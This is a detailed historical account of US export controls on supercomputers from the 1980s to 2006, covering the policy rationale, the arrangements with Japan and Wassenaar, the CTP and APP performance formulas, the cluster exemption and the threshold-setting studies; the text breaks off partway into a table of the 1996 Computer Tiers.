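# US supercomputer export controls in the 1990s and the safeguard plans imposed on buyers

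## Why the United States controlled supercomputer exports

From the mid-1980s into the 2000s, the United States placed special controls on foreign sales of its fastest computers. For many destinations, a manufacturer needed the Commerce Department's permission to ship one. The department often granted permission only after the buyer had signed a safeguard plan, a written commitment about who would use the computer and for what. American export rules called these machines supercomputers until January 1996 and high-performance computers (HPCs) after that. Officials identified them by their calculated speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

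The controls grew out of a much broader system. The United States had restricted exports since before the Second World War, at first to secure wartime supplies, and Congress continued the practice with the Export Control Act of 1949, according to the House Select Committee report *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*. Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer bound for a communist country needed explicit approval. Controls that broad became hard to enforce once factories around the world were making millions of personal computers. The supercomputer rules covered far fewer machines but more countries. American firms needed permission to sell a supercomputer even to most friendly states, because Soviet scientists might be able to use it there.

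In *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford study sponsored by the Commerce and Defense departments, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart reduced the case for the controls to three premises: some problems of great importance to national security require supercomputers, countries that worry the United States have the scientific and military skill to work on those problems, and the machines have features that make control possible. If either of the first two is false, the government has no reason to control the machines, and if the third is false, it has no means. They thought all three premises held during the Cold War but held less strongly by 1995.

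### The machines and their makers

A supercomputer of the late 1980s was typically a single large machine for scientific arithmetic. Much of its speed came from vector processing, in which one instruction applies to many numbers. A scalar processor carries out only one operation per instruction. Vector processing suits problems like weather forecasting, in which the computer repeats the same calculation for thousands of points on a map. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) puts the speed of the few supercomputers that existed before the 1990s in the low hundreds of MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). A new desktop computer in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

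The American company Cray Research introduced the first commercial supercomputers in the mid-1970s. IBM was another large American maker, and Japanese companies, including NEC, entered the field in the early 1980s. Customers used the machines to simulate car crashes and integrated circuits, search for oil and gas using seismic data, and design drugs.

Supercomputers were rare. The State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of secret papers since declassified, reports 109 supercomputers of American origin worldwide, excluding those at the Defense Department. Of these, 65 were in the United States (29 at government installations, 30 with private owners and 6 at universities) and 44 were abroad. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, attributes the early success of the controls to the machines' large size, their small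 number and buyers' long dependence on the manufacturer for support. A government that acquired one secretly would have struggled to hide it or keep it running.

### The uses that worried officials

The main concern was nuclear weapon design. The American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore had bought and sponsored supercomputers for decades. *The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories*, a history of that relationship, describes two kinds of calculation behind their demand. In mesh computation, designers divide the weapon into a grid of small cells and calculate how conditions in each cell change from one instant to the next. In Monte Carlo modelling, the computer follows large numbers of particles, such as neutrons, through randomly chosen collisions and adds up the results. *Designing the Third World Bomb*, by the Wisconsin Project, a group that campaigned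 for tighter controls, says the simulations cover the inward shock wave that sets off a warhead, the multiplication of neutrons in the chain reaction, and the behaviour of the fusion fuel in a hydrogen bomb. According to the group, American designers optimised every nuclear and missile design on a computer before testing it physically.

Codebreaking was the other traditional justification. In 1985 officials added anti-submarine warfare and the directed-energy weapons of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. The concern about missiles was partly indirect. Stephen Bryen, an advocate of strict controls whom McLoughlin and Fergusson quote, argued that supercomputers could help China build smaller warheads, so that one missile could carry several. By the 1990s the list also included stealth aircraft, infrared trackers for incoming missiles and acoustic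 detectors for shallow water.

In 1985, officials also worried about scientists from communist countries using supercomputers in the West. No policy forbade it, and such scientists had already received hundreds of hours on American machines. Some in the government thought this was enough for significant military work, though the papers give no example of any. The papers also record general agreement that a visiting scientist would be unlikely to run a weapons program if he believed someone was monitoring the machine. Much of what safeguard plans later required was based on this reasoning.

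As the Soviet bloc fell apart, attention moved to countries that might build nuclear weapons for the first time. Senator John Glenn of Ohio warned in 1989 that a country could acquire a nuclear arsenal without ever exploding a device. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War made his warning more persuasive.

### Why speed alone does not make a bomb

The designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules, and many experts held that ordinary commercial computers were enough to design a nuclear weapon. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that the value of very fast machines lies in designing later, more sophisticated generations of weapons. Designing those weapons also requires codes, the simulation programs that describe how the materials behave. Designers build and check these codes partly with measurements from real nuclear tests. Few countries have conducted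 such tests, and those that have guard the data closely.

The same supercomputer was more useful to some buyers than to others. Russia and China had nuclear test data, so a faster machine could reduce the number of further tests they needed and help them hide their progress. A country that had never tested a weapon would have little data for checking an elaborate simulation. That weakens the fear of "virtual" testing by newcomers, but it doesn't rule out a simple first bomb.

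How much a supercomputer could help a weapons program also depended on the buyer's experience. The House Select Committee that investigated technology transfers to China in 1998, chaired by Representative Christopher Cox, was highly critical of computer sales and judged that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work. But it also said that China still needed application software, weapon test data, controlled production processes and the ability to integrate whole systems to get the full benefit.

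Skill could also make up for slow hardware. In the early 1990s, Russian industry had not yet manufactured a chip as dense as the Intel 386 used in American desktops. In *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), the Russian co-authors, one of whom headed computational mathematics at the Arzamas-16 weapons centre, nevertheless considered that better models and algorithms had compensated very successfully in high-priority work. They were in a position to know, although they also had an interest in saying so.

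*Export Controls*, a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains that the MTOPS figure measures a computer's theoretical speed, not how fast it will run a given application. The controls can still be defended on more modest grounds. *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office that served Congress, presents export controls as a way to make a weapons programme more expensive and difficult, giving diplomacy and other measures more time to work.

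### CoCom, Japan and Wassenaar

American controls could achieve little if other countries sold the same goods. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union and its satellites. The committee met in Paris and kept a common list of controlled goods, and any member could block another's sale. The countries it targeted were called "CoCom-proscribed". After the Soviet bloc collapsed, the members could no longer agree on which countries to target, and they abolished the committee in the spring of 1994.

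CoCom did not deal with sales to friendly countries, so the United States made a separate arrangement for supercomputers with Japan, the only other country manufacturing them at the time. American officials decided in March 1984 to seek the arrangement, and Japan agreed to make "no access" for nationals of proscribed countries a condition of its foreign sales. West Germany also took part. The State Department still treated the arrangement's existence as classified in August 1985.

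The United States had not yet applied the rule at home. By that August, Japan had refused about three dozen visas on these grounds, while American negotiators could tell their partners only that domestic measures were under review. At a meeting on 12 August, most agencies supported a strict ban on proscribed nationals using government-owned supercomputers. The Energy Department and the White House science office did not back the ban, saying that nobody had briefed them on the threat. The officials chose to consult academics before deciding on university and private machines. They acknowledged in their options paper that a ban would block benign research and that some academics would see it as a restriction on scientific freedom.

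American manufacturers complained that Tokyo enforced the guidelines less strictly than Washington and let Japanese firms sell where American firms could not. The two governments also disagreed about the performance threshold for the joint controls, which Washington raised to 2,000 MTOPS on its own initiative in 1993. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, Japan protested and went only to 1,500. In 1994 the United States adopted 1,500 for its own definition of a supercomputer. Johnston attributes the lower American figure to lobbying by nonproliferation advocates at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. That lobbying and Japan's protest may both have played a part.

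Negotiations on the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, ended in July 1996. It covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. Members report transfers of dual-use goods twice a year and tell one another within 60 days when they refuse a licence for the more sensitive items. But no member can veto another's sale or stop it from "undercutting", which means selling what a fellow member has just refused to sell. A strict American rule was therefore more likely than under CoCom to send orders to foreign competitors.

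### How officials decided an application

The State Department licenses weapons exports, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses exports of reactors and nuclear material, and the Treasury administers embargoes. Computers are dual-use goods, so the Commerce Department licensed their export under the Export Administration Act, through its Bureau of Export Administration (BXA). The bureau was renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2002. The act lapsed in August 1994, and the president kept its rules in force by executive order.

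An individual licence, called a validated licence in the early 1990s, permitted one named sale. GAO auditors reported in 1994 that nuclear concerns made one necessary in three cases: when an item was potentially significant for nuclear explosives, when an item controlled for some other reason was going to a nuclear user or a nuclear use, and when the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that an item of any kind would serve a prohibited nuclear activity. An ordinary computer could therefore need a licence because of its intended user or use.

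The exporter applied to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), with details of the machine, the buyer and the intended work. BXA could consult the Defense Department, the State Department, the arms control agency and the intelligence agencies. Nuclear-related applications were supposed to go to the Energy Department, but in practice Energy had delegated part of its review back to Commerce. Cases that Commerce or Energy thought needed wider review or refusal went to an interagency committee, the Subgroup on Nuclear Export Coordination, and then to more senior officials if necessary. Approval to export a supercomputer normally came with safeguards to prevent proscribed nationals and anyone engaged in weapons work from using it.

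A general licence, called a licence exception from 1996, let exporters ship without applying for permission if the sale met published conditions, such as a maximum speed and an acceptable country and user. The exporter checked those conditions and certified on the shipping documents that the sale met them. When the government moved a class of computers from individual licences to exceptions, as it did on a large scale in 1996, the seller became responsible for judging whether the buyer was telling the truth. Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project, called the result a "dishonor system".

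Industry supported the change, arguing that export controls reduced sales. A Sun Microsystems representative told Congress in 1994 that his company's products had an average life of 18 months, so a slow review could use up much of a computer's time on the market. The Council on Competitiveness, a business group, estimated the losses from the remaining controls at about $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that reliable figures for such losses were hard to find, and noted that many of industry's complaints concerned CoCom and other foreign policy controls rather than those against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Advocates of strict controls answered that some lost business was acceptable and that other suppliers would follow an American example in time. They pointed to nuclear exports, where European and Russian suppliers took 12 years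 to adopt an inspection requirement that the United States had imposed alone in 1978.

The Defense Department had often resisted exports that the Commerce Department favoured, but by the autumn of 1993 both agreed that the export-control thresholds for computers were unrealistically low.

### Chronology, 1984 to 2006

The United States and Japan concluded their arrangement in 1984 and revised it in 1986, 1990 and 1994. Congress defined a supercomputer in a 1988 trade act, and in 1990 the Commerce Department replaced that definition with three thresholds for different groups of countries. By 1992 the threshold was 195 MTOPS. The Clinton administration raised it in 1993, and CoCom ended the following spring. In October 1995 President Clinton announced a system that sorted all countries into four tiers by risk. It took effect in January 1996, six months before the Wassenaar negotiations finished.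 In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister revealed that his ministry had obtained American machines for a nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. That November Congress passed a law requiring advance notice of many sales and inspections after delivery. China agreed to terms for these inspections in 1998. Thresholds then rose several times, and from March 2002 exporters could send computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS to China or Russia under a licence exception. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 to keep the 1997 requirements. The Wassenaar members approved a new measure of computing speed in December 2005, but as of January 2006 the United States had not yet added it to its regulations.

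## How a computer's power was measured

From August 1991 until April 2006, American exporters calculated a computer's MTOPS figure with a formula called composite theoretical performance (CTP). They could do this from the manufacturer's specifications, without running the machine.

Officials preferred a paper calculation to a timed test for practical reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), which explains the formula that replaced CTP, lists four requirements for an export rating: it must be easy to complete, be independent of software, be open to government audit, and give each computer a single number. A timed test fails the second requirement because careful tuning and a better compiler, the program that turns a scientist's code into machine instructions, can double the speed at which the same computer runs the same application.

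For much of the 1990s, exporters used the version of the formula in the Bureau of Export Administration's February 1994 rule, *Computers*. The formula is based on computing elements. An element is typically one arithmetic and logic unit, the circuit that adds, multiplies or compares numbers, and a chip may contain several. The exporter rates each element, adjusts the rating for the size of the numbers it handles, and combines the adjusted ratings into one figure.

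### The three steps of the formula

The exporter first calculates the effective calculating rate, R, in millions per second, from the time t, in microseconds, that an element needs for one operation. Most scientific simulation uses floating-point numbers, which have a fraction and an exponent, as in scientific notation. For these, R is 1/t, where t is the time for addition or multiplication, whichever is faster. For integer addition, R is 1/(3t), a third of the floating-point rate for the same t. An element that completes one floating-point addition in every cycle of a 100 MHz clock has a t of 0.01 microseconds, so its R is 100.

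Notes in the rule explain how to determine t. Many processors work like an assembly line, starting a new operation before finishing the last one, and the exporter rates these at the pace they reach once the line is full. The exporter must use the shortest time the manufacturer certifies, excluding special cases such as multiplying by 0 or 1. If a unit performs an addition and a multiplication in the same cycle, the exporter treats it as two computing elements.

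The second step adjusts R for word length (WL), the number of bits in each number the element handles. The result is the element's theoretical performance, TP:

TP = R × L, where L = 1/3 + WL/96

L is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers, so the 100 MHz element would score 100, 67 or 50. L never falls below 1/3, however short the word. Six 16-bit integer additions count for as much as one 64-bit floating-point addition, although they are of little use to a physicist simulating a shock wave.

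The third step combines the elements. The exporter lists them from fastest to slowest, counts the first in full and multiplies each of the others by a coefficient C:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + C₃ × TP₃ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

The coefficient, C, depends on how strongly the elements are connected. If they share memory, C is 0.75 for every element after the first, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (2006) reprint of the formula. If each element or group has its own memory and exchanges data over channels, C is 0.75 for elements 2 to 32, 0.60 for 33 to 64, 0.45 for 65 to 256, and 0.30 for the rest.

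The exporter then multiplies these last coefficients by a factor k, which lowers them when channels are slow. To find k, the exporter adds up the maximum data rates of all the channels that reach an element or group and divides the total by 20 megabytes per second. A group with 10 megabytes per second of channel capacity has a k of 0.5. The maximum k is 1, so a link of 2,000 megabytes per second counts the same as one of 20.

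Because the coefficients fall, the formula rates a large machine well below the sum of its elements. For a computer with 1,024 elements of 200 MTOPS each, separate memories and fast channels, the formula gives 72,050 MTOPS, about 35 per cent of the 204,800 that simple addition gives.

### One set of processors, two ratings

A smaller system shows how the steps fit together. It has 32 nodes, each of which is a small computer with two 64-bit floating-point elements of 200 MTOPS that share memory. (Real nodes would also have integer units, which this example ignores.) The rule tells exporters to work out the shared-memory groups first, so the calculation starts with a single node:

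200 + 0.75 × 200 = 350 MTOPS

Suppose the manufacturer joins the nodes with purpose-built channels carrying at least 20 megabytes per second to each one, so that k is 1. Each node now counts as a group, and its coefficient depends on the number of the first element in it. Node 2 begins with element 3 and node 16 with element 31, so nodes 2 to 16 take 0.75. Node 17 begins with element 33, so nodes 17 to 32 take 0.60. The whole system comes to:

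350 × (1 + 15 × 0.75 + 16 × 0.60) = 350 × 21.85 = 7,647.5 MTOPS

That is about 60 per cent of the 12,800 MTOPS that simple addition would give. It is also just over the 7,000 MTOPS threshold above which, from January 1996, even a civilian buyer in Russia or China needed a licence.

Slower channels lower the rating. At 10 megabytes per second, k is 0.5, but this reduction does not apply to elements 2 to 12 when the groups are faster than 50 MTOPS, as they are here. Nodes 2 to 6 therefore stay at 0.75, while nodes 7 to 16 drop to 0.375 and nodes 17 to 32 drop to 0.30. The system's rating is then 4,655 MTOPS.

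If the buyer instead connects the same 32 nodes with a local area network, the kind ordinarily used to link office computers, the formula does not combine their ratings. Each node is still rated at 350 MTOPS, and that would be true even with 3,200 nodes.

### The network exclusion

Two notes in the 1994 rule determined which computing elements exporters had to aggregate. Under one, exporters were not to aggregate elements that communicated through local or wide area networks, shared input/output connections, input/output controllers, or any interconnection "implemented by software". The other required them to aggregate elements that operated simultaneously and either shared memory or used specially designed hardware. If a manufacturer's manual or brochure claimed parallel operation, the Bureau of Export Administration assumed that the parts ran simultaneously.

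The exclusion made sense in 1994 because, as McLoughlin and Fergusson note, almost all high-performance computers were stand-alone machines. Exporters selling single computers also could not reliably know what customers would later connect them to. Without such a rule, any office network of desktop computers might have qualified as a supercomputer.

But it also gave sellers and buyers an obvious way round the thresholds. Without concealing anything, a company could sell a customer any number of modest machines, each rated separately, which the customer could then connect with standard equipment. In the example above, each 350 MTOPS node would have been within the 500 MTOPS that the 1994 rule allowed under a general licence to eligible countries on its nuclear nonproliferation list.

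To guard against upgrades, the rule barred exporters from using that general licence for equipment they knew would raise a computer's CTP to the supercomputer level. As worded, however, this did not cover an ordinary cluster. By definition, linking computers over a local area network does not change their CTP, even if it makes them more useful.

Exporters also rated a computer by its configuration at shipment. In an example from GAO, a machine with four processor slots but only one processor installed would probably not need an export licence, and the customer could then fill the empty slots with three more processors, which were not controlled. Some experts suggested rating every machine by its maximum potential performance instead. Critics replied that users could still cluster computers after delivery, and that next-generation chips would make a machine's potential hard to determine in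 advance.

### Theoretical speed and achieved speed

Before CTP took effect, Gordon Bell attacked it in *If you like pointless exercises* as a measure that "has no physical significance". Bell was chief scientist at Stardent, a computer manufacturer, and wanted lighter controls. The existing measure, the processor data rate, was close to the peak speed that manufacturers advertised for 64-bit arithmetic, and an engineer could check it by experiment. Bell objected that no machine could ever reach its CTP, because the figure combined logical, integer and floating-point operations with word lengths and what he called random constants. He added that a device doing fast logical operations on 16-bit data could have the same CTP as a scientific computer.

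Bell wanted the government to set thresholds using test programs the industry already knew, such as Linpack, which times a computer as it solves a large set of linear equations. Officials could choose one or two tests depending on whether they wanted to restrict weapons calculations, real-time control or codebreaking.

A test of this kind measures achieved speed, which is usually lower than the theoretical figure. According to HPCwire's *ExaFLOPS; You Keep Using That Word*, people in the early days of clustering tended to rate a cluster by adding up the speeds of its servers, but the speed it achieved was often quite a bit lower. The standard test also uses the whole machine at once, so a single failed node makes the run fail.

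Much of the difference arises because a processor has to wait for data to reach it. A program that constantly fetches new data from memory may leave the arithmetic units idle most of the time. GAO reported in December 2000 that the MTOPS figure took no account of memory retrieval times, interconnection methods or the speed of the internal bus, the set of wires that carries data between a computer's parts. GAO also called the measure heavily, if not exclusively, dependent on the processor's clock rate. This was slightly overstated, since the formula also counted operations per cycle and gave some weight to the speed of channels. But GAO was right about memory, because the formula assigned shared memory a value of 0.75 whether it was fast or slow.

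In December 1997, officials, manufacturers and academics met under Defense Department auspices to assess how much this mattered in practice. They concluded that the performance of delivered systems varied by a factor of two relative to the MTOPS figure, and that rapid changes in technology might soon widen the gap. An error of that size is tolerable when a threshold separates desktops from machines a hundred times faster, but much harder to defend when two competing products fall on either side of it.

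The rating was an even poorer guide to what a buyer could do with the machine. GAO cited the 1998 study by Goodman and colleagues, which warned that MTOPS levels were only rough indicators. Even if scientists had solved a problem on a computer with a certain rating, some computers with higher ratings might be unable to solve it, and some with lower ratings might be able to.

### The search for a better measure

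By 2000, officials in the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments and people in industry broadly agreed that MTOPS needed replacing, but they found it harder to agree on a substitute. A Commerce Department advisory committee with members from government and industry studied three candidates, and GAO recorded the objections to each.

The committee considered counting processors, a simple method that would not have needed revising each time chips became faster. But specialists did not agree on what a processor was, and an unusually powerful single processor would have needed an exception. The committee also considered electrical power, using a Japanese environmental measure that related watts per MTOPS to the size of the box, but rejected it because two equally capable systems in different boxes would have received different scores.

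The third candidate was Linpack, the kind of test that Bell had recommended. The committee called it an accepted industry standard and suggested further study, but the result depended on the operating system, and an exporter might not know which one the customer would use. Some industry representatives added that manufacturers would never agree on a benchmark, and that computer designers would find ways around any benchmark the government chose.

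Another proposal, from the Defense Department's programme for modernising its own computing, was to measure how much data could travel between a processor and its main memory. This would have addressed the omission critics complained about most and distinguished traditional supercomputers, which have very fast memory, from machines built out of ordinary parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security later said it had rejected all these alternatives because they raised problems of definition or required manufacturers to disclose even more confidential information than CTP did.

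The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, concluded in a 2001 report quoted by McLoughlin and Fergusson that neither MTOPS "nor any other parameter" was adequate. Defenders of MTOPS accepted that it was imperfect, but said it gave everyone a common way to classify every type of computer, which was better than having none.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

The replacement came into force on 24 April 2006. The advisory committee developed it, the United States and Japan proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the members accepted it unanimously. Its name is Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), and its unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion adjusted floating-point operations per second. The formula is much shorter than the old one:

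APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

Here R is a processor's peak rate for 64-bit or longer floating-point additions and multiplications, calculated as results per clock cycle times clock speed. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. Each core of a multi-core chip counts as a processor. The new formula dropped the coefficients that fell from 0.75 to 0.30, the word-length factor and the penalty for slow channels.

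The 32-node system from the earlier example has 64 elements, each producing 200 million results per second, for a combined peak of 0.0128 teraflops. With purpose-built channels and ordinary processors, it rates 0.00384 WT. With vector processors, its rating would be three times as high. The new licensing threshold was 0.75 WT.

The main reason for the change was that CTP ranked computers in the wrong order. The Defense, State, Energy and Commerce departments thought it failed to separate cheap systems of mass-produced processors from the vector machines that mattered most to national security. Part of the problem was that CTP gave too much credit for operations on short words. By the 2000s, ordinary desktop chips had multimedia instructions that performed many of these operations at once, and counting them could overstate a chip's scientific capability by up to a factor of two. Bell's original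 complaint had been similar, and the new formula returned to something like the measure he had defended. The CTP calculation had also become so complicated that it sometimes required confidential design details, and experts disagreed about the results.

The committee that drafted APP included manufacturers, who stood to gain from lighter treatment of mass-market machines. The Defense and Energy departments had carried out their own assessment of requirements and benchmark tests in 2004, so the government did not rely on the manufacturers' word alone. The weights are still crude, and the Bureau of Industry and Security describes 0.3 as a rough approximation of how non-vector machines compared with vector machines over a range of applications. APP also ignores memory and is a peak figure, which the bureau's guide calls a "not to exceed" value.

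MTOPS can't be converted to WT at a fixed rate. For some secondary controls, officials found a chip whose CTP matched the old limit, calculated its APP and rounded up, which turned 28,000 MTOPS into 0.002 WT. The main limit went from 190,000 MTOPS to 0.75 WT, 375 times the 0.002 WT limit, because officials set it by reassessing which machines they could and should control.

### What the new measure changed for clusters

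The exclusion for ordinary networks survived almost word for word. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its guide how exporters should apply it, "consistent with past practice in applying CTP". They did not have to aggregate computers linked by common industry-standard networks, among them Ethernet, Fibre Channel, InfiniBand and Myrinet. They did have to aggregate those linked by a manufacturer's own high-performance network, such as SGI's NUMAlink or IBM's High Performance Switch. The guide works through real products, including these:

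| System | Processors | Connection | Rating (WT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of AMD Opteron servers | 4 per node, any number of nodes | Gigabit Ethernet | 0.00624 |
| Cray XT3 | 1,024 | Cray's own network | 1.597 |
| SGI Altix 4700 | 10,240, in 20 nodes of 512 | NUMAlink within a node, InfiniBand and Ethernet between nodes | 0.983 |
| NEC SX-8 (vector) | 512 | Purpose-built switch | 7.373 |

The first two systems use Opteron processors of the same speed. A buyer with 256 of the servers would have owned as many processors as the XT3 contains, yet the XT3's rating is 256 times that of one server. A manufacturer could use the distinction within a single product, such as the Altix. If exporters had counted all 10,240 processors, the system's rating would have been about 19.7 WT. A version with no more than 390 processors in each node would have stayed under 0.75 WT however many nodes the customer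 bought.

Whether a network counted depended on whether it was standard or proprietary, regardless of its speed. Gigabit Ethernet did not count, although it can carry 125 megabytes per second, six times the rate at which a purpose-built channel received full credit in 1994. A practical argument supported this distinction. Officials and industry representatives had told GAO in 2000 that standard networking equipment was cheap and available around the world, and that only some high-end products were controllable, because they were proprietary and buyers depended on the manufacturer for support. The 2006 rule also kept a separate control on specially designed equipment for linking computers at more than 1.25 gigabytes per second, but exempted network access controllers.

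APP confirmed the existing exemption for assembled clusters and introduced a less strict rating for large single machines built from ordinary processors. Every computer at or below the old limit of 190,000 MTOPS fell below 0.75 WT, as did some above it. The bureau expected licence applications for high-performance computers to fall by about 90 per cent, or six applications, over the next six months.

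Computers designed for other kinds of work scored close to zero. Sun's T2000 server, whose chip had eight integer cores sharing one floating-point unit, rated 0.00011 WT, less than a tenth of the rating of a single Opteron core. A processor that could not handle 64-bit numbers scored zero, however fast it was with shorter ones. Much of the arithmetic in artificial intelligence now uses shorter numbers, and the United States rates AI chips with a different formula.

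## Where the licence thresholds were set and how countries were sorted

In the early 1990s, a computer sale needed an individual licence if the machine's CTP crossed the lowest threshold, which varied with the destination. At 195 MTOPS, the machine legally counted as a supercomputer, so its use was subject to safeguards and Japan had 30 days to review the application.

### From a list of names to 195 MTOPS

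For the first seven years of their arrangement, the United States and Japan had no agreed threshold. Goodman and colleagues recount that the two governments kept a list of the ten or so fastest computers by name, and that Commerce Department officials worked out the definition and the safeguards informally with the few manufacturers involved. New models came under the controls if they exceeded 100 megaflops (100 million floating-point operations per second). Because the terms were unpublished, manufacturers came to regard the decisions as arbitrary.

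After Congress asked for a definition of a supercomputer in 1988, the Commerce Department proposed a threshold of 160 megaflops, the theoretical peak of the Cray-1. In January 1990 it proposed three thresholds instead (100, 150 and 300 megaflops), each with its own level of safeguards. The final threshold of 195 MTOPS was agreed in new talks with Japan, which ran from March to June 1991. One MTOPS was roughly equivalent to one megaflops, so the new threshold was only a little above the peak speed of the Cray-1, a machine from the 1970s.

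The two governments also sorted countries by how much supervision a buyer needed. Sales between the United States and Japan carried no controls, and major allies such as Britain and France faced minimal requirements. Buyers in a somewhat larger group, which included South Korea and Sweden, had to sign a safeguard plan. Buyers in a fourth group also needed a certification from their government. All the safeguards applied on paper to restricted countries such as Iran, but officials would generally refuse the licence.

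Below 195 MTOPS, the threshold for a supercomputer, the rules depended on the destination. For many friendly countries, a general licence covered all these slower machines, so exporters needed individual licences only for supercomputers. China did not qualify for the general licence, so exporters needed individual licences to send slower machines there too. For Iran and Syria, the requirement began at 6 MTOPS.

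By 1993 some workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers used, counted as supercomputers under the export rules. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics that February, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company was already building workstations that exceeded it.

### 2,000 announced, 1,500 agreed

In September 1993 the Trade Promotion Coordinating Committee, an interdepartmental body preparing a plan to increase American exports, recommended that the United States open negotiations with Japan to set the supercomputer threshold at 2,000 MTOPS. Negotiators met in October and agreed on 1,500 MTOPS in December.

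On 24 February 1994, the Bureau of Export Administration raised the supercomputer threshold from 195 to 1,500 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In the same notice, it said the United States was still seeking 2,000. This suggests that Japan was the main obstacle to the higher figure, more than lobbying by the arms control agency.

The bureau raised the lower thresholds at the same time. Exporters could send computers of up to 260 MTOPS to most of the world, including China, under a general licence. The same rule set a ceiling of 500 MTOPS for eligible countries on the nuclear nonproliferation list, while other eligible countries could receive up to 1,000. A 1,200 MTOPS machine therefore needed an individual licence even for a buyer in an eligible country, although it was no longer classed as a supercomputer.

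The 1994 rule also freed foreign buyers from the conditions of their individual licences once their computers became eligible for a general licence, although they remained liable for earlier violations. Raising a threshold could therefore end restrictions on computers already abroad.

### How the Stanford team looked for a threshold

Early in 1995 an interagency group chaired by the National Security Council ordered a study of the arrangement with Japan. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart had from late April to late July to do the work. They thought earlier thresholds had come from contentious bargaining without good data, and they wanted a procedure that others could inspect and repeat.

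Setting the thresholds began with a lower bound, the speed below which control stops being practical. This is the speed of the most powerful Western computer that nobody can effectively track or of the most powerful computer that countries of concern can build or obtain for themselves, whichever is higher. A threshold below this bound burdens manufacturers and discredits the controls without denying anyone much computing power.

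In 1995 Western products determined the lower bound for the licence threshold. American companies were by then selling machines with up to 64 processors sharing one memory. China's Galaxy-II, which passed state testing in 1992, reached 400 megaflops, and India's Param 8600 had a theoretical peak of 1,500 megaflops.

Goodman and colleagues treated controllability as a matter of degree and acknowledged that it was partly subjective, because it depended on how much cost people would tolerate. Small machines are easier to move than large ones, and older machines are more likely to have been resold. Manufacturers have more trouble knowing the final customer when they sell through dealers or in large numbers. Companies' estimates of when tracking becomes difficult ranged from about 200 installed units to several thousand. An entry price below about half a million dollars also makes control harder,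 because university and corporate departments can then buy the machine from their own budgets.

Upgrades after delivery were especially troublesome. Silicon Graphics had sold several thousand of its Challenge machines, many through other firms, and a small version cost a few hundred thousand dollars or less. The company was confident it knew where nearly all the machines were, but it could not know how many processors customers had since added.

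The researchers estimated that a model became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped, once a second-hand market had formed. They could therefore make short-range forecasts, because the machines that would be uncontrollable in 1997 were already coming onto the market in 1995. They put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

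Clusters did not count towards these figures because the networks joining their computers had 10 to 100 times less capacity, and correspondingly longer delays, than the links inside a single parallel machine. A threshold based on a cluster's nominal speed would have removed the licence requirement for single machines that were useful for a much wider range of work.

The upper bound was based on the military work that the government wanted to obstruct. The team asked specialists for the least powerful computer that could still do a given job usefully, then looked up its CTP. The limit was often time, since a codebreaker might need a key within 24 hours, and an aircraft designer works much better with results ready the next morning. The team also used a Defense Department database of about 700 applications, although it was less precise and consistent than they wanted.

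A chart showed each application as a stalactite whose tip marked the minimum speed the job required. The tip moved slowly down as programmers found more efficient methods, while the speed of uncontrollable machines rose towards it from below. Once the two met, export controls could no longer keep the necessary hardware from a determined buyer. This had already happened with the design of the F-22 fighter, which engineers could by then do on a machine less powerful than a supercomputer.

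The upper bound is the lowest tip above the lower bound. In 1995 the team found a group of research and development applications starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of military operations starting at about 10,000. The second group included detailed weather forecasting, battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

Officials could justify a threshold only between the two bounds. A cautious government would set it near the lower bound, to control everything it could. A government concerned only with particular military uses would set it just below the upper bound. To take sales into account, the team suggested that the threshold should ideally be above the performance of a large group of popular machines and below what a large group of military applications needed. It advised against setting the threshold just above the needs of a group of applications, because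 machines sold without a licence could then run all of them.

On the 1995 figures, the gap ran from about 5,000 MTOPS to just under 7,000 and was forecast to close within about two years, as the lower bound passed 7,000. Applications at 10,000 MTOPS would then set the top of a new gap, which was also forecast to close before 2000. Goodman and colleagues therefore recommended reviewing the bounds at least once a year. They also conjectured that most national security applications could already run on uncontrollable computers, or would be able to by the end of the decade, in which case the government would eventually have nothing left to protect by this method.

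### The four Computer Tiers

President Clinton announced new controls on 6 October 1995, and they took effect on 22 January 1996. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) justifies the controls with findings that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available on open international markets within two years and that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more had a significant number of strategic applications. Both numbers closely follow the Stanford results.

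The bureau put every country into one of four Computer Tiers. The export figures below are GAO's count of machines rated at 2,000 MTOPS or more.

| Tier | Countries | Allowed without an individual licence | Policy on licence applications | HPCs exported, January 1996 to September 1997 |
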